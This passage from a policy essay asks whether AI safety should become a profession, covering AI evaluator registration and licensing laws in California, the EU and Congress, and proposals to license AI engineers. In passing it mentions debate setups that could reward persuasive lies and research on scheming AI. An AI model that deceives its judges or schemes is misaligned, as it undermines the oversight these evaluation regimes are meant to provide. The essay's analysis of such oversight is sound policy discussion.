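Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, replies that treating AI as an exception ignores history. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity each developed a specialised science, but all of them use redundancy, continuous monitoring, and technical standards backed by rules that change as evidence accumulates. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness directives through decades of learning from failures. This answer is good for most AI products but less convincing for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, the case that most troubles supporters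 of a new profession. The history also gives their position some support, because a new hazard can create a new occupation within an older safety tradition, as radiation did with health physics.

### Many kinds of expert

The argument from breadth goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which asked psychologists and others to join the field. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, were studying debate between AI systems. The method rests on the hypothesis that the best way to win is to give a true and useful answer, and whether this holds depends on the human judge. A judge who can follow an argument and admit a mistake may reach conclusions they could not have reached alone, but one who likes having their prejudices confirmed will reward persuasive lies. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves people's judgement above some threshold of ability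 and worsens it below.

Machine learning research alone could not show which side of the threshold people are on. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people played every part, including the AI debaters, partly because the models of 2019 could not yet argue well in ordinary language. The experiments required people who could study human judgement rigorously, and Irving and Askell thought these might come from psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, or from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law.

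The paper's proposal was narrower than its title suggests. It called for social scientists to work closely with machine learning researchers, but not for everyone to join one occupation. The range of work has widened since then. Evaluators who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need biologists, companies need security specialists to prevent theft of their models, and lawyers have to interpret new statutes.

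However, surgeons, pharmacists and hospital engineers work together while remaining in separate professions. Safety engineers can make the same argument about AI, since they already recommend teams whose members cover one another's gaps. The best reply is that someone has to judge the team's combined results, because the company may draw the wrong conclusion from them even if the biologist, the security specialist and the psychologist each do their own job properly. A profession could train people to make that judgement. As in medicine, members might first learn a common foundation, covering how models learn, how tests mislead and what harms AI has caused, and then specialise. But supporters have said much more about which fields to include than about what every member would need to know.

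### The field's name and its own institutions

The field took its name from engineering. In a paper with Spellchecker, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as the short form. They acknowledge that someone may have used the phrase informally before and that a 1995 article had "Safe AI" in its title. Before 2010, most people called the subject "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI".

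Yampolskiy chose the new name to distinguish his approach from machine ethics. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he opposed building machines that make moral decisions and called for "a new science of safety engineering" instead. He explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation concerned with superintelligent AI, that machine ethics tries to build an artificial moral judge, while safety engineering treats AI as a product that must follow its specifications. Under the safety engineering approach, a military drone could look for targets, but a person would have to decide whether to fire.

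The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, answered that such constraints would not be enough for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, whose goals would have to match people's. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only on machines that are not fully autonomous. He thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them.

So the name gives safety engineers less support than it appears to. Yampolskiy was asking for a new science, and in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox even rejected proposals to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour. A similar idea is central to Leveson's approach. Today's AI agents fall between the two cases in the interview. They do a lot by themselves, but people still supervise them to some extent and can switch them off.

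The field then grew mostly outside engineering and largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago. Most academics long regarded the subject as fringe, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Researchers built their own places to publish, mainly the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They also set up their own training programmes, and applications to MATS, one of the main fellowships, rose about twentyfold in three years. Much of the money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million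 since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI.

The Alignment Forum admits members somewhat as a profession does, with peers judging competence. A researcher has to earn the "significant trust" of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment is not enough. But the standard is informal, and people who don't meet it can still do the same work.

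Governments began founding AI safety institutes in 2023. The British and American ones have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a professional body. The association brings together the AI safety and AI ethics communities, but nobody needs its approval to work in either field.

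Building separate institutions let AI safety researchers move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. But working separately also meant less outside scrutiny. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream conferences. Others have warned that research on scheming AI could repeat the failures of ape-language research 50 years ago, because a small, close-knit group may read too much into what it sees. A profession with open standards and outside reviewers might correct these problems, though it might make them worse if the same small group ran it.

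### Which harms would count

The founders of a new profession would write their idea of harm into its syllabus and code of conduct. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that this idea could be narrow. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold the community together: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In the paper's account, the typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and keeps reading research posted to the forums. The recruit learns which dangers matter most from the same people who teach how to study them. The community's main ideas come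 from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out its neighbours, so their work is better evidence of where the ideas came from than of how many people in AI safety hold them today. Companies and governments have since hired many people who never took part in the forums. Published research is also more varied than the community's reputation suggests. Kasirzadeh reports that very few of the 383 papers in the earlier review with Gyevnar dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete safety techniques. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still thought that emphasizing existential risk could drive away people with other reasons to work on safety, and could lead those who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures.

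The obvious remedy is to include other harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and the mistreatment of workers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour this partly on technical grounds. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields. Fearnley and Habli recount that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used a similarly broad definition of safety in 2023, which covered discriminatory hiring software, damage to democratic institutions, and poor working conditions among the people whose labour goes into AI.

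Others think this stretches the word too far. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that safety now included "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and find new roles for laid-off staff. Fearnley and Habli warn that if "safety" covers every good property of a model, a company can present a general improvement in the model's abilities as progress on safety.

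Part of the dispute comes from competition for money and attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that people in AI ethics say talk of extinction diverts talent and funding from those whom AI already harms, while people in AI safety say calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Some also fear that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not.

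AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. However, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the divide is less sharp than these figures suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that safety papers were becoming more similar to ethics papers, although AI writing tools may have contributed by making papers sound alike. Ethics researchers still did almost all the work on algorithmic management of workers, and safety researchers did almost all the work on collusion between AI agents. Both groups worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

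These shared problems could form part of a common syllabus. Whether someone is checking a hiring tool or a frontier model, they need to know when a good test score means the system will behave well in use. Without a common syllabus, a joint profession might end up in what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", with safety and ethics specialists attending the same conferences but misunderstanding each other.

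However, Wilensky found that an occupation struggles to claim special authority when its knowledge is too general, and a profession widened to cover bias, working conditions, biological weapons and rogue agents could easily have this problem. To ease it, a legislature could list the harms that practitioners must assess, and the professional body could test whether they know how to assess them. Starr wanted a similar division, with engineers measuring risks and the public deciding how much risk to accept. The profession would still have some influence over the legislature's list, because legislators would probably ask its members for advice.

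## The case for a profession of AI evaluators

A profession of evaluators could exist without an agreed definition of AI safety. Its supporters would let anyone study alignment or build a model, as now, and would set entry rules only for people who check AI systems and report their findings to others. Lawmakers have been more receptive to this idea than to chartered safety engineers or a new interdisciplinary profession. In 2026 California enacted two laws on who may check AI systems, and a state report then recommended licences.

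### The precedent in finance

AI evaluators are usually compared to financial auditors. An American company may let anyone keep its books, and its finance director needs no licence. But investors can't inspect the books, and managers, who can, have reasons to make the results look good. In 1896 New York created the title of certified public accountant for people who passed a state examination. In 1933, after the stock market crash, Congress required companies selling new securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their financial statements. This gave accountants a task that companies could not do for themselves, without anyone first having to decide who counted as an expert on business.

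AI developers also publish statements that outsiders can't check. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that a 2025 state law, SB 53, requires developers of large models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk. The models and most of the test results stay inside the company. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two audit laws in September 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

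A profession of AI evaluators avoids the main weakness in the case for an interdisciplinary profession, because an examiner can test whether someone can plan an evaluation, run it and judge how far to trust the result. A philosopher who writes about power-seeking machines would stay outside the profession without being any worse off. Regulators would also have an easier job, because they could later compare an evaluator's signed report with what the model did.

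Accountants, however, compare a company's statements with detailed accounting rules, and AI evaluators have few such rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI an open technical and policy challenge, partly because assessors struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know. Credit rating agencies are a less flattering precedent than accountants. The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* likened an early Californian plan for private AI regulators to these agencies and asked whether it risked a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

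### What evaluators do

People were auditing algorithms long before chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts that American Airlines extended its flight booking program to other airlines in the 1980s, and that an audit found it listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the system's whole commercial purpose. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which the company later confirmed.

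These auditors worked largely from a system's outputs, which limits what anyone can learn. The committee points out that it is easy to check whether a calculator adds correctly, but nearly impossible to work out from outside how much weight an admissions algorithm gives to essays, grades and extracurricular activities. Much of the work that grew out of these cases concerns discrimination. Since 2023, for instance, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

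Evaluators of frontier models mostly look for dangerous abilities. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team first decides what help would matter, such as getting a novice past a laboratory step where most novices fail, and writes tasks that stand in for that step. It then tries hard to get the model's best performance on those tasks, since a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. It compares the result with what people achieve without the model. Finally, someone has to judge what the result means for the decision to release the model.

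Other evaluators examine the company. Anthropic published a framework describing this work in June 2026, and the Assembly committee reproduces much of it. The evaluator would read an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report, use its most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the rigour of the report's analysis, whether the company had good reason to redact parts of the public version, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the report's main claims. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

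Testing a model for biological knowledge and reviewing a company's reasoning take different skills, and evaluation requires others as well. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports on guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology. The guidelines recommend that evaluation teams draw on experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and that they examine the incentives inside AI companies. No one person could learn all of that, so evaluators too would probably need common training in test design, evidence and independence before they specialised.

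### Associations and the September letter

Auditors of algorithms and evaluators of frontier models have formed separate bodies, neither of which can stop anyone from practising. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, founded in 2023, grew out of work on bias and accountability and wants to organise algorithmic auditing as a profession. The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that independently evaluate advanced AI.

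Evaluators have also begun to set out the conditions they need. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They urged the leading companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control of their findings and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

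This group cares more about editorial control and access than about credentials. A licence would be of little use to evaluators if the company could keep them away from its best model or suppress their reports. Governments have shown some interest in the same demands. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, and United Nations officials attended the New York launch of a new evaluators' group that same month.

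### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's law, makes registration compulsory. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what an applicant must supply:

- a business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which the applicant conducts audits;
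- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words; and
- a standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

The law sets no examination. The agency will publish the applicant's details beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not examine their own work or hold an interest that would impair their independence, apart from a reasonable fee. A firm may not assign someone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule. It would have affected a small pool of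 people who change jobs often. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, respectively.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, and if it finds a violation it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. This gives the state some control over bad auditors, but only after they have started work.

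The law also covers only part of the field. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A team that checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably need to register, but a team that tests whether a new model can write malicious software, without reference to any California law, probably would not. A journalist who repeated ProPublica's investigation also seems to be exempt, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Independent critics can therefore work without registering, but the register will omit much of the testing that made evaluators prominent.

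Investors read a financial auditor's opinion alongside the company's accounts, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish an AI auditor's findings. It requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company and keep the records for ten years. The law also gives auditors no right of access to models, though they must describe in the report any important gaps in what they could examine. On both publication and access, the law falls well short of what the September letter's signatories wanted.

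### Designated verification organisations

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write the criteria for designation. It must consider, at a minimum, how well the organisation can assess risks and choose methods for doing so, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its payment may not depend on the result.

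This is the closest American law has come so far to testing the competence of AI evaluators, but the content of the test has not been written yet. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on the standards. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the grounds it must consider include misrepresentation, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

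SB 813 went much further when McNerney introduced it in 2025. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. A later version reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would write safety standards. The final law has neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

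The law firm whose summary appears on Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, though it finds the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt a company that had ignored its findings. California has set rules for IVOs, but it doesn't require developers to hire one, or to undergo a covered audit at all, as a condition of operating in the state.

AB 1405 gave the agency until January 1, 2029 to open the register, and SB 813 gave it until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, the agency must now publish the criteria by May 1, 2027 and open the register by December 1, 2027. The May date applies only to the criteria, although the Mondaq summary gives both dates for the register. The order doesn't change when the ban on unregistered audits takes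 effect, so auditors will be able to register for about 13 months before they have to.

### The accountants' head start

Licensed accountants will enter this market under special rules. AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence requirements if they follow California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code and attestation standards. (Attestation is an accountant's formal report on someone else's claim.) They also satisfy its rules on the contents of audit reports if the report covers the subjects the law requires.

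The exemption for accountants extends to the duty to assemble a team with the specialised skills for the audit, and to any further professional standards the agency adopts later. If the agency later required auditors to pass an examination in machine learning, accountants could argue that meeting their own profession's standard of competence was enough. The agency must also refer cases against accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates them under its own procedures.

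This is the kind of contest that Abbott described. "Internal controls" is an accountant's term, and an earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit differently, as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Accountants have advantages under the version that passed, because they know how to document evidence and reject a client's explanation, and they have a licensing board that can end their careers. But few of them know how to draw a hidden ability out of a language model. A profession that grew from AB 1405 alone might be good at checking whether a company had followed its safety procedures but poor at judging whether those procedures worked.

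### The proposal to license evaluators

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, which came out in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI who has long argued that governments should license private regulators. Under the proposal, CalMatters reports, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

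California's proposal would make evaluation compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing at every stage, from training to deployment, against baseline standards that the state would set. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Evaluators would therefore have a large part in deciding what the state's standards meant in practice, whereas financial auditors apply accounting rules that other bodies write.

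None of this binds anyone unless the legislature acts. The report also covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. Its advisers argue that credentialing auditors would make it easier to evaluate those harms later. That seems plausible for the institutions, since a licensing office can add a subject, but less so for the evaluators, since someone licensed to test for biological weapons has learned little about bias in hiring.

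Supporters of evaluation disagree about whether requiring it by law would make it better. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will stage tests to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy warns that companies that commission an assessment only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right, depending on the company. A developer that would otherwise never have let an evaluator in will learn something from even a minimal audit, but one that already works closely with evaluators may start treating them as inspectors.

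### Congress, Anthropic and the White House

Federal proposals also differ on whether to use a register or a licence. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote. The draft bill that Transformer described would license auditors.

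Anthropic's position has changed. In 2024 the company argued that the law would probably come to require third-party testing, but that nobody yet knew which standards to use. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with aircraft and called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this bill, evaluators would register but would not need a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

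There is a reasonable case for registration at this stage. If nobody has agreed on good methods, a licensing board may judge applicants by degrees and paperwork, which would favour large firms. But a register admits anyone who fills in the form, so a developer that wants a lenient evaluator can look for one. Anthropic would be a client of these evaluators, so its preference for registration, the lighter rule, deserves some caution, even though the company asked for compulsory testing before most of its rivals did.

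The White House has relied on voluntary safety commitments, which companies made under an accord signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might be expected to examine, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

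### Europe's notified bodies

Before the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, its member states already designated outside organisations, called notified bodies, to check certain products, such as medical devices, before they go on sale. The Act extends this system to some high-risk AI. An organisation applies to a national authority and must show that it has suitable procedures, cybersecurity and liability insurance. It must be independent of the developer and the developer's competitors, and it may not sell them consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must also have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the legal requirements. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the body stops meeting these conditions.

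This is stricter than California's register, but developers of most high-risk systems never need a notified body. For example, developers of AI used in hiring or education assess their own compliance. Outside assessment applies mainly to AI in products that already required it and to some biometric systems, especially where the developer has not fully applied a recognised European standard. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act, enforced by the European Commission. Europe's most detailed rules on evaluators' competence therefore apply to areas outside frontier AI.

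Existing inspectors also have a head start in Europe, as accountants do in California. A notified body that already checks medical devices can assess the AI in them if the authorities have confirmed that it meets certain requirements in the Act on independence and expertise.

The table compares the Californian and European routes.

| Route | Who may act | Test of competence | Who can remove them | Is an audit compulsory? |
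|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | Anyone on the state register | No examination; auditors must ensure that their teams have the right skills | Government Operations Agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants | No |
| SB 813 (law) | Auditors that seek and receive designation as IVOs | State criteria, due by May 2027 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| California's November 2026 report (proposal) | Licensed IVOs | Technical expertise and independence, as conditions of the licence | The state | Yes, for developers of advanced models |
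| EU AI Act (law) | Notified bodies | A national authority checks staff, procedures and independence | The national authority | Only for some high-risk systems |

### Firms or individuals

These routes deal mainly with organisations. An individual may register under AB 1405, but nobody will check what that person knows, and the European rules assess a body's staff as a group. This makes sense when the work needs a team of biologists, programmers and lawyers. But an evaluator who leaves a designated firm takes no credential along, and one whose careless work led a firm to lose its designation could start again at another. In American accountancy, states license individual accountants and also issue permits to firms. By Ní Fhaoláin and Hines's distinction, rules for organisations can produce a well-regulated industry without producing a profession.

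If a profession of evaluators develops, it will have reached some of Wilensky's stages in an unusual order. Legislators have already written its first register and much of its code of conduct, but universities have not yet settled how to train its members, and no national association has gained real standing. Britain has its own plans for AI assurance, and private companies sell certificates in AI auditing, but no regulator accepts these certificates as proof that the holder can evaluate a frontier model.

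Safety engineers would also object that evaluation comes too late. Designers who analyse hazards as they work can still change the design cheaply. An evaluator who receives a finished model can report that it is dangerous, but by then the developer has chosen the training data, spent the money and promised customers a release date. California's November report would bring evaluators in during training, which would help, but they would still be examining decisions made by other people, who would need no safety qualification.

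## The case for making safety the duty of those who build AI

The people who design an AI system can prevent problems that an evaluator can only report, so some would make safety the designers' duty. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, thinks safety should be part of what researchers mean by AI, so that nobody would need a separate field for it. Several lawyers and computer scientists want legislation to make AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine, whose members owe duties to the public.

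### Bridges that stay up

Russell often compares AI safety to bridge building. Civil engineers have no separate subject of bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he uses nuclear fusion instead, arguing that AI researchers should treat keeping AI beneficial as a normal part of their own subject, "just as containment is a part of fusion research". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes Russell's summary of a lecture that shared the slides' title and called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

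AI researchers have usually tried to make machines better at reaching the goals they are given. If a goal leaves out something people care about, the machine's best plan will often push that thing to an extreme. For example, a machine told only to cure cancer as fast as possible might run dangerous experiments on millions of people. A more capable machine would carry out such a plan more effectively, so progress in the usual sense makes the problem worse. Russell would instead have researchers build machines that start out unsure what people want, learn it by observing them, and act cautiously in the meantime. Researchers would also analyse how much harm a machine's wrong guesses could do. Someone building such a machine could not separate the safety work from the rest.

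In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says engineers should make AI systems safe by construction, so that a properly built system would need no testing. The whole field of AI, not just AI safety, would have to become more like aviation and nuclear power and less like "avant-garde cookery theater".

The bridge comparison describes a goal for AI better than it describes AI today. A civil engineer can calculate how much weight a beam will bear before anyone makes it, but nobody can calculate in advance everything a language model will do, so developers depend on the testing that Russell hopes to make unnecessary. Bridge building also makes safety everyone's concern while leaving some of it to specialists, such as engineers who study wind or metal fatigue.

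Companies can also use the idea to avoid scrutiny. When Glass.ai counted Anthropic's safety staff, the company objected that all its main teams work on safety. That may be true, but if everyone is responsible, an outsider can't tell who should have caught a particular mistake. Civil engineers deal with this by having a named, licensed engineer approve the design, and supporters of the second version want AI engineers to do the same.

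### Why written principles were not enough

AI companies and governments began by publishing statements of principle. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cited at least 84 initiatives that had done so. Many had chosen principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Those principles have influenced how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt doubted they would work as well in AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

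Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. When an employer buys a system that scores job applicants, the applicants bear its mistakes, but the developer's first duty is to its shareholders. Doctors have also learned what a good doctor does from a long history of cases, some of them terrible, and their ethics committees and professional boards turn principles into rules for particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, whereas a member expelled from one of the main computing associations can go on working.

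Mittelstadt also reviewed the evidence on codes of ethics. In one study, the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering other occupations found no discernible effect from simply having a code. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, the surgeon Suskind (2025) wants AI engineers to take an oath as new doctors do. The evidence on codes suggests that an oath would change little unless someone could punish those who broke it.

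Mittelstadt therefore suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He found it odd to license doctors but not the people who build machines to do some of a doctor's work. He did not expect licensing to happen soon, partly because earlier schemes to license computing professionals had won little support.

### Sharma's licensed profession

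Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest proposal. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), published online in Lawfare, outlined it, and the law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) developed it. The law review article begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients or predicting the course of the disease. One review examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use, but some hospitals were already using such tools. Sharma blames basic engineering errors, such as bad data, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals. Sharma argues that in a licensed profession the errors would be malpractice, and engineers would hesitate to sell the tools.

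Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would study at accredited universities. Very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma would make them compulsory so that engineers learn what harm their work can do. Engineers would then need a licence to build commercial AI products. Academic research and open-source work would not require one, just as a scientist can study a new treatment without a licence to treat patients. Sharma wants the licence to keep out people who lack the skills. It would belong to the engineer, not the employer, so engineers could more easily leave a large company and start a rival.

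The profession would write detailed guidelines for its members. Sharma would model them on the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft standards and inviting public criticism.

Such guidelines would affect court cases. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the defendant followed practices the profession accepts, as described by other members who testify. Sharma would apply this "customary" standard of care to AI engineers. It would protect a careful engineer whose system failed anyway, and one who followed a minority opinion with respectable support. Sharma argues that courts will apply this standard only to occupations that require a licence.

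People harmed by an engineer's malpractice could sue even if they had never been the engineer's customers. Today many lawsuits against technology companies fail early, partly because Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for material that other people supply. Sharma thinks malpractice claims could avoid many of these barriers. If the guidelines also required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors keep notes, plaintiffs would be more likely to find out where the mistake was made. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, so they would have a reason not to demand dangerous shortcuts.

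A professional tribunal could also fine, suspend or strike off an engineer, even over a harm that could not be taken to court. Sharma's example is the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee found that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives a product its final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming.

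Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, extends earlier work on malpractice by software developers to AI, but thinks it is too early to apply a malpractice standard. For now, Choi prefers strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts could later use the malpractice standard for work that requires judgement and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts have agreed on a baseline. Sharma replies that immature standards are a reason to create the profession, because its members would then have to improve them. But if the standard is based on custom and most engineers test their models badly, an engineer can defend bad testing as normal practice. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it gives an engineer no professional rule to cite when an employer asks for something dangerous.

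Professions can also protect themselves at the public's expense. Sharma acknowledges that American medical boards are short of money and slow to discipline doctors, and that doctors have used licensing rules to limit competition. To address these problems, Sharma proposes a well-funded federal board on which practising engineers do not hold a majority, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards.

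### When one engineer refuses

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) give a different reason for licensing. Developers had approached them at conferences to ask whether they should risk their jobs over work they thought unethical. In one example, developers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool might make it perform worse, and management may threaten to replace anyone who complains. Society would do best if every developer refused such work, but each one who refuses bears the consequences alone.

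Strümke and colleagues give no figures, but some invented ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose an engineer values the job at 10 points and the harm from the tool at −12. Building the tool is then worth 10 − 12 = −2. If the engineer refuses and the employer is certain to find a replacement, the engineer loses the job and the harm happens anyway, which is worth −12. So even an engineer who cares more about the harm than about the job does better by building the tool.

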